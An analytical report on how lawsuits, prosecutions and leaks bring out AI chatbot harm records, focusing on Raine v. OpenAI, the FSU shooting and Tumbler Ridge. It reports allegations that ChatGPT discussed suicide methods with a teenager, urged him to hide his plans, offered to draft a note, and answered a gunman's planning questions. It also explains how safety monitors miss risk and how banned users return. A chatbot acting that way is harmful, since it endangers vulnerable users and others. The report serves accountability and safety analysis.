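# Litigation Discovery as a De Facto Incident Reporting System for AI Harms

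## How a lawsuit brings out an AI company's records

Litigation discovery is the stage of a lawsuit in which each side, preparing for trial, can compel the other to hand over documents, data and sworn testimony. Discovery reaches further in the United States than in other countries, and as a side effect, documents that a company meant to keep private can end up in a public court file. Since 2023, families, crime victims, publishers and state governments have sued the makers of AI chatbots. These suits, along with related police work and press reporting, have revealed private conversations, the risk scores that software assigned to them, and accounts of what company staff decided to do.

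Other industries, such as airlines and drug makers, learn about harm more directly through incident reporting regimes, which are standing rules or schemes for sending reports of defined harmful events to a body that collects them. These regimes are meant to detect harmful events, compare them, and warn others who could suffer or cause the same harm. For AI, laws of this kind are recent, and most of what outsiders know about individual chatbot cases has come from courts, prosecutors and journalists. How far that can replace incident reporting depends first on how a lawsuit works.

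### From the server to the courtroom

Suppose a user tells a chatbot over several weeks that he plans to hurt someone. The company's servers store a chat log of his messages and the system's replies, with times and other technical data. A moderation classifier, a program that rates messages or images for risks such as self-harm or violence, may attach scores to some of them. If he instead runs a downloaded model on his own computer, no company has a log because the chat doesn't pass through a company's servers.

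The log must also still exist when a plaintiff seeks it. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, keeps ordinary chats until the user deletes them. It then schedules them for permanent erasure within 30 days, according to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, unless it has already disconnected them from the account or must keep them longer for security or legal reasons. A user who deletes a chat out of shame may therefore destroy the best evidence. Anthropic, whose chatbot is Claude, keeps conversations that its automated systems flag as breaking its usage policy for up to two years, and the classification scores for up to seven. A plaintiff who sues late could therefore obtain the scores but not the conversation.

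Once a company expects a lawsuit, it must keep relevant evidence, and a judge can also issue a preservation order forbidding it to delete records. These orders can be broad. VentureBeat reported that one in 2025 led OpenAI to keep deleted and temporary chats, which angered users who had thought those chats were gone. But both the duty and the order apply only after someone has thought of suing.

A plaintiff also needs a lawyer. American injury lawyers are mostly paid a share of what their clients win, so they look for grave harm, a defendant with money and a transcript that a jury will understand. A death with a long chat log on an unlocked phone meets these criteria, but a hundred people who each got slightly dangerous medical advice probably do not. A family that does not know a chatbot was involved will not call a lawyer about it. This creates selection bias, because the cases that become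 lawsuits differ systematically from those that do not.

A lawsuit opens with a complaint, which sets out the plaintiff's unproven allegations. It is normally public from the day of filing, and some lawyers treat it as a publication in its own right. Tech Justice Law (2026), an organisation that represents plaintiffs, put three complaints against OpenAI online when it announced the suits in October 2026. Plaintiffs quote what helps their case. Several complaints can also look like more evidence than they are. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, and *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports large identical passages in the filings. The states had coordinated and shared counsel.

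The company usually responds with a motion to dismiss, which argues that the plaintiff would have no legal claim even if every factual allegation were true. Judges often pause discovery while they decide the motion, so a successful one can end the case before the company has to produce its records. OpenAI has moved to dismiss suits over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University (FSU). It told a federal court that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that, in a filing against three suits, the company also argued that ChatGPT is not a product and that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information. If the court agrees, those plaintiffs may never learn what OpenAI's monitors recorded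 about the gunman's account.

If the suit survives, the plaintiff can demand documents, send written questions, question employees under oath and subpoena outsiders. Only at this stage can the plaintiff reliably obtain the company's internal records, such as classifier scores, staff messages about an account, drafts of safety rules and pre-launch tests. The federal rules allow a party to obtain unprivileged material that is relevant to a claim or defence and proportionate to the needs of the case. Privilege protects confidential communications with lawyers, but companies can claim it too broadly. In litigation over social media addiction, a federal judge ordered Meta in September 2026 to review its privilege claims on 300 documents. The plaintiffs' lawyers had alleged a "culture of privilege abuse", and their evidence, according to Law360's *Meta Celebrates 'Abuse' Of Atty-Client Privilege,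 Judge Told*, included Instagram hats embroidered with the shorthand that lawyers use to mark withheld documents.

Most lawsuits bring out few internal records. *Discovery as Regulation* (Zambrano, 2020) cites studies in which more than half of civil cases involved little or no discovery, though those studies date from 1978 to 1998.

Even then, the public can't yet see the records. A protective order is a court order limiting who may see the material that the parties exchange in discovery. It typically lets the plaintiff's lawyers and experts read the company's confidential files but forbids them to share the contents. A lawyer who learns of a defect that also endangers users of a rival product may be barred from telling anyone outside the case. The material can become public when a party attaches it to a court filing, since filings are public by default. The company can then ask the judge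 to seal the document, which would keep it out of public view, but it must give reasons. On 3 December 2026, a judge in California found OpenAI's reasons insufficient to seal the chats of the Tumbler Ridge school shooter, as reported in The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

If a case goes to trial, exhibits and testimony are presented in open court, but cases settle much more often. The parties can settle at any step, and records that haven't been filed with the court by then usually stay private, as they did when families settled with Character.AI, a maker of companion chatbots. Protective orders often also require the plaintiff's lawyers to return or destroy the records they received.

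### Transcripts that came out before discovery

Many of the most famous chatbot transcripts owe nothing to a plaintiff's discovery. They appeared earlier, by other routes.

The simplest source is the user's own copy. ChatGPT shows people their past conversations, so a survivor, or a relative with the phone and the password, can quickly read and save them without asking the company or a judge. The parents in *Raine v. OpenAI*, a suit over a teenager's suicide, quoted his chats in the complaint. With this source, however, one side chooses the excerpts, and the copy ordinarily holds only what appeared on the screen, not what the company's staff knew.

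State officials can compel records before they sue anyone. In April 2026 Florida's attorney general opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI over the FSU shooting. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026) lists what prosecutors subpoenaed: two years of policies and training materials on users who threaten others or themselves, the rules for reporting crimes to the police, the date of every change, organisation charts and staff lists. These records would show how the company meant its system to work. The list does not include the monitoring data on the gunman's account, so the records might not show how the system handled his case.

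Companies can also fight official demands for records. British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI to produce documents about the Tumbler Ridge shooting, and the company asked the province's Supreme Court to review the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). Officials generally keep what they obtain in their files until they bring a case.

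Leaks can reveal a company's internal discussions, which no family's copy of a chat would show. In February 2026, the Wall Street Journal revealed that OpenAI staff had debated whether to warn the police about the Tumbler Ridge shooter months before the attack. Harrison Dupré summarises that account in *OpenAI Hit With Barrage of Lawsuits Over Failure to Report School Shooter*. The families sued in California after the Journal's report. But a reader of a leak cannot tell what the source held back, and nobody has tested the leaked account under oath.

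The FSU logs came from a criminal file. On 17 April 2025, a gunman killed two people on the university's campus in Tallahassee. Prosecutors charged Phoenix Ikner, a 20-year-old student, who has pleaded not guilty, according to PBS. Almost a year later, reporters obtained Ikner's conversations with ChatGPT. WKMG's *FSU shooting suspect used ChatGPT to help plan fatal attack* (2026) states that the Orlando television station got thousands of them through a public records request to the state attorney's office. The Leon County State Attorney's Office also gave more than 13,000 messages, dating back to March 2024, to the Florida Phoenix, a nonprofit news site whose report Orlando Weekly republished.

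Neither report gives the legal ground for the release, but Florida's public records law provides a likely one. The law exempts criminal investigative information from disclosure, but in the text published by the Florida Senate, the exemption does not cover most documents that prosecutors are legally required to give the person arrested. According to a 2010 ruling of the Florida District Courts of Appeal, such material becomes a public record once the state gives it to the defendant. If that is what happened here, discovery played a part, but it was the accused man's discovery from the state. No victim had yet obtained anything from OpenAI by suing, and lawyers for the family of Robert Morales, one of the dead, were still planning their case.

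The messages show that he used ChatGPT almost daily, for homework, haircuts, weight loss and his troubles with women, and that he repeatedly brought up the Oklahoma City bomber. At times the chatbot suggested a counsellor or a crisis line. On the morning of the attack he asked about guns, about how the country would react to a shooting at FSU, and about when the student union was busiest, and the chatbot answered. A complaint would naturally quote that morning's messages. The whole file lets a reader see the alarming questions as a reviewer at OpenAI would have seen them, scattered among thousands of ordinary ones. This helps in judging how hard they were to spot and how much warning had built up.

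OpenAI denies responsibility. A spokesperson told reporters that ChatGPT gave factual answers anyone could find in public sources, and that after learning of the shooting the company identified the account and shared the information with law enforcement (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The company did not answer the Florida Phoenix's questions about how its reporting system worked or when it had contacted the police.

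This route requires a living defendant. The Tumbler Ridge shooter killed herself, so she could not be prosecuted, and the logs could not enter the public record through her defence lawyer.

### Five questions and three kinds of failure

With sources this uneven, comparison with a reporting regime needs fixed questions. Five apply to every case:

1. **What does it cover?** Which harms, products and companies can come to light this way, and which never could?
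2. **How fast is it?** How much time passes between the event and the moment when someone outside the company can act on it?
3. **In what detail?** Does the record hold a few excerpts, a full log, or also the scores, staff decisions and policies behind it?
4. **Who sees it?** The parties' lawyers, a regulator, rival companies with the same defect, or everyone?
5. **Who checks it?** Can anyone independent of both sides confirm that the record is complete and true?

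The FSU logs record the conversation in detail, and reporters got them by asking, but their release took nearly a year. This kind of disclosure also depends on a crime, an arrest and a state with unusually open files. If the same conversations had ended in a suicide, there would have been no defendant to receive the evidence. Prosecutors and defence lawyers both have reason to test the logs' authenticity for their own trial, but neither has the job of comparing them with evidence from other shootings or other chatbots.

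A company's monitoring can fail in three ways. A danger goes *undetected* when the system doesn't register it. It goes *unanswered* when the system flags it but nothing effective follows, for instance because an alert reaches no one or a warning to the user has no effect. It goes *unreported* when staff know about it but don't tell any outside body. These failures need different remedies. A better classifier helps with undetected dangers but not with unreported ones, because in those cases the software worked and staff chose not to report what they knew.

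A reader cannot tell these three apart from a transcript alone, because the same messages could appear in any of them. OpenAI's statement that it identified Ikner's account after the shooting suggests an undetected danger, but only internal records could confirm or refute that. The Tumbler Ridge account, as the Journal described it, falls under *unreported*, although OpenAI maintains that its leaders saw no imminent threat. A law requiring companies to report what they know would cover cases like Tumbler Ridge if its threshold were low enough, but it would miss an undetected danger until an outsider told the company of the harm.

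### Can private lawsuits do a regulator's work?

Diego Zambrano of Stanford Law School makes the most developed argument for treating discovery as a public instrument. He observes that Congress writes broad statutes on employment, antitrust, civil rights and the environment and leaves much of the enforcement to private plaintiffs. An agency that enforces a statute can issue subpoenas. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can demand financial documents, and the Environmental Protection Agency can question polluters, without first proving a case. Private plaintiffs who do the same work need a comparable power, and broad discovery provides it. Zambrano concludes that a court weighing the cost of discovery should ask whether the case brings proportionate regulatory benefits at less cost than an agency investigation would, and give less weight to the sum in dispute. The discovery costs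 he reports are modest for most defendants, with a median of 3.3% of the amount at stake.

Zambrano's leading example is a suit by Disney shareholders over $140 million the company awarded a departing executive. Discovery produced 9,000 pages of transcripts, along with business records and private correspondence. The court found no liability in 2005, but Disney's board and some of its competitors used the documents to rebuild their governance, and the SEC drew on them for new rules. Zambrano takes the example from Gorga and Halberstam (2014), who call discovery a form of after-the-fact disclosure in *Litigation Discovery and Corporate Governance*. They argue that the threat of discovery alone has led companies to keep better records and monitor themselves more closely.

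This argument applies to chatbots only if several conditions hold. The legitimacy of Zambrano's analogy depends on a legislature's deliberate choice to empower private plaintiffs, and he says that tort claims, the ordinary suits for injury that rest mostly on state common law, may need a different theory. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs allege negligence, which is a tort. Robin Effron, reviewing the article for Jotwell, also asks whether a unified theory of discovery can leave out so much litigation. The omission matters more for how much discovery a judge should allow than for what discovery reveals; Zambrano notes that mass tort cases have similar effects.

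Two practical conditions are harder to meet. The documents have to become available outside the lawsuit despite the protective order, or competitors and regulators can't learn from them. Companies also have to respond to the prospect of discovery by keeping good records. Gorga and Halberstam wrote about corporate boards, which protect themselves in court by showing a careful paper trail. An AI company might instead keep fewer logs or ask its staff to write less down. Gorga and Halberstam also describe discovery as a complement to the regular disclosures that securities law already requires of public companies. Their evidence therefore comes from a field where lawsuits tested an existing reporting system, and it is limited evidence of how lawsuits would work without one.

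Two years before Zambrano's article, Stancil's *Discovery and the Social Benefits of Private Litigation* (2018) examined the broader claim that discovery should have a wide scope because society gains from it. Stancil, a law professor at Brigham Young University, criticizes scholars who opposed the 2015 amendments to the federal rules, which tied discovery to the needs of the case. He grants that private suits can serve public ends and that discovery can expose hidden wrongdoing, but he denies that more discovery is therefore better. To set the right amount, someone would have to define and quantify the social goal, measure how a rule change affects it, and weigh it against other uses of scarce resources. Stancil thinks nobody can do this reliably, and he makes the same objection to reformers who want less discovery.

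He also argues that society relies on plaintiffs to pursue a public good, but plaintiffs act for themselves, so their preferred approach to discovery will match society's interest only by accident. Chatbot cases offer some support. A grieving family may reasonably take a settlement that keeps the company's files secret. In the Tumbler Ridge litigation, the plaintiffs themselves asked the judge to redact possible sexual content involving a minor. The judge refused because the chatbot's responses to such prompts were a central issue, according to The Canadian Press. But some plaintiffs want publicity as much as damages, which is presumably why their lawyers post complaints online. Their interests do overlap with society's, but other plaintiffs' interests may not.

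Stancil's measurement argument is strong against claims about quantity, because nobody can say how many chatbot suits, or how much discovery in each, would give the public adequate warning. It is weaker against claims about a particular document. If a file shows that staff flagged an account and called nobody, the file is informative even if nobody can calculate the ideal scope of discovery. Zambrano compares discovery with an agency investigation, which avoids some of the difficulty because it requires only a judgment about which method does better. But that comparison depends on having an agency with the power to investigate and a record of what its investigations find, and for chatbot harms there is still little of either.

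## Raine v. OpenAI: a teenager's chats and the scores attached to them

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 26 August 2025 over the suicide of their son Adam. It was the first suit of its kind against the company, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). The complaint included what looked like OpenAI's own monitoring data on Adam, although discovery had not begun. The data's strength as evidence depends on where it came from.

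### Seven months of chats

Adam Raine, a high-school student in California, was 16 when he died. The *First Amended Complaint* by his parents' law firm, Edelson PC, gives a fuller version of the allegations than the original. Adam began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024 for geometry, chemistry and Spanish grammar. By late autumn he was writing to it about loneliness, about a dog and a grandmother who had died, and then about suicide.

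The parents allege that ChatGPT began to discuss suicide methods with him in January 2025. In March he uploaded photographs of injuries from suicide attempts. He wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans where someone would find it and stop him, and the chatbot urged him to keep it out of sight. It later offered to draft a suicide note. His use grew from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 by April. He died on 11 April 2025, a few hours after ChatGPT answered his question about a last photograph he had sent.

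His parents learned of the conversations by searching his devices. Their lawyers write that OpenAI's role would otherwise have stayed hidden forever. The parents sued four and a half months after his death, which is quick for a lawsuit but a long delay for a safety warning. They claim that OpenAI designed ChatGPT defectively, failed to warn users of its dangers and acted negligently.

### Where the scores came from

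The complaint alleges that Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT 1,275 times. It also alleges that OpenAI's system flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 181 with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. According to the complaint, flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025, and the system gave the last photograph Adam sent a self-harm score of 0%.

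Edelson PC presents these figures as "what OpenAI's own systems recorded", but the passage does not explain how the lawyers obtained those records, and there is good reason to doubt that they had them. *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Hendrix, 2025) quotes the same numbers from the original complaint on the day it was filed, so they cannot have come from discovery in this suit. The complaint also attributes the 0% score to OpenAI's Moderation API, a classifier that outside developers can use to score any text or image. Anyone who had Adam's chats could have run them through it after his death. Most of the other figures would have been even easier to produce.

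| Figure in the complaint | What someone would need to produce it |
|---|---|
| 213 and 1,275 mentions of suicide | The chats and a word search |
| 377 flagged messages, with confidence levels | OpenAI's stored scores, or the chats and the public tool |
| 0% for the last photograph | OpenAI's stored score, or the photograph and the public tool |
| 3.7 hours of use a day by March 2025 | OpenAI's usage data, or an estimate from the times of the messages |
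| His age, and his description of ChatGPT as his "primary lifeline" | The chats, or the notes in ChatGPT's memory feature, which users can read |

The family's lawyers or their experts most likely produced the scores afterwards. This is an inference, and the complaint's wording ("flagged", "scored") suggests otherwise. The account data may also have included some scores. But the family appears to have been working from outside the company. The parents plead everything beyond their own experience "upon information and belief", the usual formula for what a party believes but cannot yet prove. They also sue ten OpenAI employees as "John Does" because they do not know who made the decisions.

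Whether the scores were recorded at the time or produced later matters for the claim that OpenAI knew. If someone ran the classifier later, the scores show that OpenAI's technology could recognise danger in these messages, but not that it did so at the time, because the live system may have used a different version or threshold. If the scores are stored records, a program registered the danger while Adam was alive, but it is still unclear whether an alert reached anyone. Neither case shows that OpenAI knew the way a teacher who had read the messages would have known.

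The parents may not need to show that much, because negligence depends on what a reasonably careful company would have done. OpenAI offers other businesses a tool for detecting self-harm, so it will find it hard to argue that it could not detect it itself. Discovery could easily settle the factual question if OpenAI still has the scores it stored for this account and their timestamps.

### What a message-by-message score misses

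A classifier of this kind scores each message on its own, and a separate rule determines what happens when a score passes a threshold.

Suppose the threshold is 50% and a user sends twenty messages that each score 10%. None of them triggers an alert. But if the scores were true probabilities and independent of each other, the chance that at least one message was a real sign of danger would be 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Messages from one person are not independent, so the real figure would be lower. The twenty messages together are still stronger evidence of danger than any one alone, but a system that scores each message separately doesn't take this into account.

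The last photograph is the clearest example. Its meaning came from months of earlier text. A score of 0% is unsurprising from a program that analyzed only the image, however terrible the score looks in hindsight.

Conversation-level monitoring tries to fix this by adding up signals over a whole chat, or over weeks of chats. The parents allege that OpenAI had this ability and that, applied to Adam's conversations, it "would have revealed" isolation, research into methods and a timeline. (The conditional is telling: they do not allege there that OpenAI ran such an analysis.)

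Such a monitor is harder to design than the complaint suggests. Flagged messages rose roughly eightfold between December and April, but Adam was also writing far more. If each "chat" is a message, two or three flags a week at a few dozen chats a day is about one message in a hundred, and so is 20 flags a week at 300 chats a day. These are rough numbers from slightly different months, but they suggest that a monitor tracking the proportion of alarming messages might have registered almost no change. Tracking the count would have revealed a steep rise, but it would also have raised more alarms about anyone who writes a lot, such as a novelist with a dark plot. Either kind of monitor requires the company to store and analyse long private histories, and the number of alerts depends on how common such conversations are.

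Still, the weakness of message-level scoring explains only part of what the parents allege. Twenty-three messages scored above 90%. If the live system produced similar scores, no clever analysis of patterns was necessary, because a simple alarm set at 90% would have gone off 23 times. The photograph belongs under *undetected*, as far as the classifier is concerned. The high-scoring messages belong under *unanswered*. The complaint's account of the monitoring describes only software, not an employee who knew, so nothing in it belongs under *unreported*. (Whether staff should call the police is the issue in the Tumbler Ridge case.)

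What should have followed an alert is disputed. The parents argue that ChatGPT should have ended the conversation, and they point out that it already refused requests for copyrighted text and for certain images of public figures. In both examples they quote, however, ChatGPT declined only one request, and in the second it went on to offer other help. The examples show that OpenAI could block an answer, but not that it routinely ended conversations. ChatGPT could also have refused to give information about suicide methods while continuing to talk. There is a serious case for this, since a chatbot that stops responding may leave a suicidal person alone at night.

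According to the complaint, OpenAI's rules moved away from refusal. In July 2022, OpenAI's guidelines required ChatGPT to decline self-harm content with a reply such as "I can't answer that". In May 2024, OpenAI instructed it to give users space to feel heard and not to quit the conversation, but also not to encourage or enable self-harm. In February 2025, OpenAI took suicide and self-harm off its list of disallowed content and asked for extra care instead. The parents say Adam's use soared after that change. The timing is suggestive at most, because his use could have risen for other reasons, and a published rule does not show when the live model's behaviour changed.

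### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI responded in court on 25 November 2025, calling the death a tragedy and denying that ChatGPT had caused it. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports OpenAI's main defence, which is that the chatbot directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it he had significant risk factors for self-harm, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for several years before he first used it. OpenAI also said Adam told ChatGPT that he had repeatedly reached out to people around him and that they had ignored him, according to Claims Journal (2025). Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, called the filing disturbing. He said OpenAI was blaming everyone else, including Adam, for breaking its terms of use by talking to ChatGPT in the way it was programmed to respond.

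The earlier risk factors bear on causation because a person who was already at risk might have died without the chatbot, and no transcript can show whether that would have happened. But prior risk does not defeat the claim, since a product can make an existing danger worse, and safeguards are meant for people already at risk.

The hundred referrals to crisis resources both help and hurt OpenAI's defence. They suggest that ChatGPT did not simply encourage him, as the complaint's opening pages would lead a reader to think. But they also show that ChatGPT had, in some working sense, detected that he might be in danger. On OpenAI's own account, then, much of the risk was detected but not adequately answered. By the fiftieth referral, the company had evidence that referrals were not enough. This evidence is stronger than the scores because it comes from the defendant and does not depend on who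 ran the classifier.

OpenAI itself described how this can happen in a blog post on the day of the suit, which the amended complaint quotes. The post said that safeguards work best in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly point to a hotline at first but, many messages later, give an answer that breaks the rules. Fixing this weakness in the chatbot's replies would not fix the monitoring classifier's failure to detect patterns, or vice versa.

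The parents point to two scores that OpenAI published for GPT-4o, the model Adam used. It had a perfect score for handling requests for self-harm instructions when testers sent it one prompt at a time. In conversations of several turns, it scored 73.5%, according to OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5, GPT-4o's successor. The parents conclude that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o almost entirely with single prompts. The gap is consistent with that conclusion, but it measures the effect of conversation length alone only if the prompts in the two tests were equally hard.

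### Excerpts, counts and the sealed transcript

OpenAI's main objection to the evidence is that the family quoted selectively. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), the company states that the original complaint included "selective portions of his chats that require more context", and that OpenAI had supplied this context and given the court the transcripts under seal. In an update on 17 December, it added that the family had chosen to keep only a select portion sealed and that OpenAI would follow the court's decision.

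The objection has some merit. In the complaint's summary, ChatGPT answers Adam's last question with a short confirmation. About sixty paragraphs later, the lawyers quote more of the same reply, including a qualification and the words "If you're asking this for any non-technical reason—I'm here." The longer quotation also includes more technical detail, which hurts OpenAI, and it still omits parts of the reply.

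OpenAI's filing is also selective. Like an excerpt, the count "more than 100 times" leaves out context. If most of the referrals came in the autumn and few in April, they support the parents' account that the safeguards wore away. If they continued to the last night, they support OpenAI's claim that it kept trying, but also raise the question of why it tried nothing else. It also matters whether a referral stood alone or came in the same message as an answer that helped him plan.

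The totals also depend on who is counting. Free Press Journal's *Here's What A Teen Spoke To ChatGPT* reports that The Washington Post found 74 warnings against suicide in Adam's account data, which the family's lawyers had provided. That figure and OpenAI's can both be right, because OpenAI counted referrals to "crisis resources and trusted individuals", which could include advice to talk to a parent. The counts may also overlap. A message that names a suicide hotline contains the word "suicide", so some of ChatGPT's 1,275 mentions of suicide, which the parents present as evidence of harm, may also be in OpenAI's count of referrals to help.

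Both sides agree that ChatGPT referred Adam to help lines. In a New York Times report archived by the AI Incident Database, Adam's father recalls seeing help-line messages repeatedly in the chats. An excerpt can prove that ChatGPT produced certain words, but showing how it usually behaved, or how its behaviour changed, requires the whole dated transcript and a counting rule that someone else can apply. A judge and jury can get both, but outside researchers can get them only if the court leaves enough of the transcript unsealed. On that question, the family's wish for openness conflicts with OpenAI's stated concern for privacy, whatever other motives each side may have.

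### What OpenAI changed after the suit

OpenAI first responded in a blog post on 26 August 2025, acknowledging that some safeguards might not work in longer conversations and saying it was working to prevent that (Los Angeles Times, 2025). In September it introduced parental controls, which let parents limit how a teenager uses ChatGPT and notify them if the system finds signs of distress. According to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), by February 2026 the company was planning a "trusted contact" feature that would let adults name someone for ChatGPT to notify, and had developed tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health.

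These measures match the allegations closely. The alerts bring in a human being to respond to danger that had gone unanswered, and the longer tests address the gap between single prompts and real use. OpenAI published its account of the product's failures with suicidal users on the day a family sued over one, so the suit, or the publicity around it, very likely determined the timing.

Whether the suit caused the changes themselves is less certain. OpenAI could not have researched in a day the weakness in long conversations, and the parents argue that it had known of the problem for some time. It had published the multi-turn test results on 7 August, nineteen days before the suit. That undercuts the complaint's claim that OpenAI admitted the flaw only after the lawsuit had exposed its testing, since the lawsuit's evidence came from OpenAI's own report. Other pressures were also building, as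 Character.AI was already facing a similar suit and the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into chatbots and children that covered OpenAI. Internal planning documents could show whether OpenAI had scheduled parental controls before August or moved them up.

A later case is reason for caution about how much the changes achieved. Charbel Habib, a Lebanese engineer, alleges that ChatGPT encouraged dark philosophical ideas in his 15-year-old son Mathias, who died by suicide in April 2026. According to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), the suit alleges that when Mathias expressed suicidal thoughts in late March, ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services. OpenAI had introduced its parental controls half a year earlier. One unproven allegation cannot show that the controls failed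 in general, but it does point to a limit. Such controls depend on a parent seeing a reason to use them, and Habib said the family had not been worried.

He told KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. Like the Raines' word counts, that figure can be counted from the chats alone.

### Proceeding No. 5431

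In November 2025, lawyers for seven other plaintiffs asked California's courts to coordinate eight suits against OpenAI, including *Raine*, under one judge. They expected discovery to involve terabytes of data and questioning many witnesses, and wanted to avoid doing that work eight times. OpenAI supported the request. The Raines and another plaintiff, First County Bank, opposed it.

Judge Stephen Murphy granted coordination of the cases, by then twelve, on 3 February 2026. His order, San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), created Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431 and paused every case until a coordination trial judge took over. During the pause, nobody could ask the court to compel discovery or challenge a complaint, but the parties still had to negotiate in good faith over existing discovery disputes. OpenAI was still waiting for a judge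 to be assigned on 27 February, so the oldest case, whose plaintiffs had not wanted to join the others, was paused for at least three weeks.

Bernard and Hendrix report that lawyers filed four more private suits, including Habib's, in October 2026, and that these were expected to join the proceeding. By 1 December it included 33 cases before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal. This growth could make it much easier to learn about failures. One family can ask what OpenAI's monitors recorded about one teenager, but lawyers with access to the records of 33 users could check whether the same alerts went unanswered across cases. A protective order could still keep the findings from the public.

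OpenAI argues here too that ChatGPT is a service, not a product, which would take it outside product liability law and its stricter standards. The families answer that they are suing over design choices, such as putting emotional intimacy ahead of safety, and that these are defects like any other. If OpenAI wins this argument, the families would still have their negligence claims, for which the stored scores and who saw them matter even more.

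## The Tumbler Ridge shooting: an account flagged, banned and not reported

The monitoring evidence in *Raine* describes only software, but in the Tumbler Ridge case OpenAI employees read a user's conversations about gun violence, debated whether to call the police and did not call. Eight months later the user killed eight people. OpenAI accepts that outline, so the main disputes in the lawsuits are over who decided not to call, what rule they applied and whether a call would have changed anything.

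### Two accounts

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. About a dozen employees reviewed the conversations, according to The Next Web (2026). Some of them saw signs of an imminent risk to others and recommended contacting the Canadian police. Company leaders decided against it. OpenAI banned the account but did not report it to any outside body.

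Van Rootselaar then opened a second account. On 10 February 2026, aged 18, she killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and finally herself. Around two dozen other people were injured. OpenAI says it found the second account only after her name became public.

The Wall Street Journal reported the internal debate later that month, and the first lawsuit came in March. In late April the families of seven people killed or injured sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in federal court in San Francisco. On 2 September, students, teachers and a principal who had been at the school filed thirty more complaints, according to Bond's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). British Columbia filed its own suit in California on 21 September. By then OpenAI had filed dozens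 of motions to dismiss the victims' lawsuits, according to Weichel's *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (2026).

The first account belongs under *unreported*. The software flagged it, and the reviewers took the alert seriously enough to ban the user. But a ban is a remedy for misuse of a product, and only the police or someone close to Van Rootselaar could have protected the people at risk in Tumbler Ridge. *Unreported* therefore fits better than *unanswered*, though the danger could be called that too, because the ban did not keep her off ChatGPT for long. The ban may have made matters worse in one respect, since OpenAI lost sight of a user whom some of its staff considered dangerous, and nobody else had been told to watch her. Threat assessment specialists told Mother Jones, for *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting*, that attackers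 often get past such restrictions and keep refining their plans.

The second account looks *undetected*, though there is less public evidence about it. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, on 26 February, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, Ann O'Leary (2026), wrote that the company has a system for recognising banned users who return, but that "despite this detection system" it discovered the account only after the shooter's name became public. OpenAI then gave the account to the police. The company declined to answer when Mother Jones asked about the account.

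OpenAI failed to connect the new account with the banned one, but a classifier may still have flagged messages in the new account. A reviewer may then have dismissed them, taking the writer for a first-time offender. In that case, OpenAI detected the danger but did not act on it, and a better system for spotting returning users would fix only part of the problem. OpenAI's stored scores for the second account, if they still exist, would show whether the classifier flagged anything.

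### "Imminent and credible"

On 28 April, two months after the letter, OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explained how a conversation can lead to a police report. OpenAI says classifiers and other automated tools first flag an account. Trained reviewers then read the flagged material in context, including the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or escalate the case. A small number of escalated cases get a deeper investigation, in which staff rate the risk against structured criteria. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

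The test in June 2025 appears to have been narrower. O'Leary wrote that the company "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold. That wording excludes rage and fantasy, however violent, if there is no plan. It also excludes plans that the writer does not mean or could not carry out, and serious plans for a distant date.

Van Rootselaar attacked eight months after the ban. If "imminent" has its ordinary meaning, OpenAI's leaders may have applied their rule correctly and still reached a disastrous result. The fault would then lie with the people who wrote the rule rather than those who applied it, though they may be the same people. The employees who wanted to call the police evidently read the same messages differently. An outsider can't tell which reading fits better without seeing the messages and the written criteria.

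The plaintiffs want the courts to apply a different rule. One of the April suits, brought for Maya Gebala, a 12-year-old whom the shooter left with catastrophic injuries, invokes *Tarasoff*, a 1970s California ruling that requires a psychotherapist who knows, or should know, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to take reasonable care to protect the potential victim. The suit argues that ChatGPT in effect practised psychology without a licence, and that OpenAI thereby took on a therapist's duty. *Tarasoff* helps the plaintiffs because it depends more on how serious the danger is than on how soon it might occur. But the analogy is imperfect, because a therapist has examined the patient and California law has since tied the duty to victims whom the therapist can reasonably identify. The complaints allege a threat to "real people", which may not be enough if the chats named no person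 or school.

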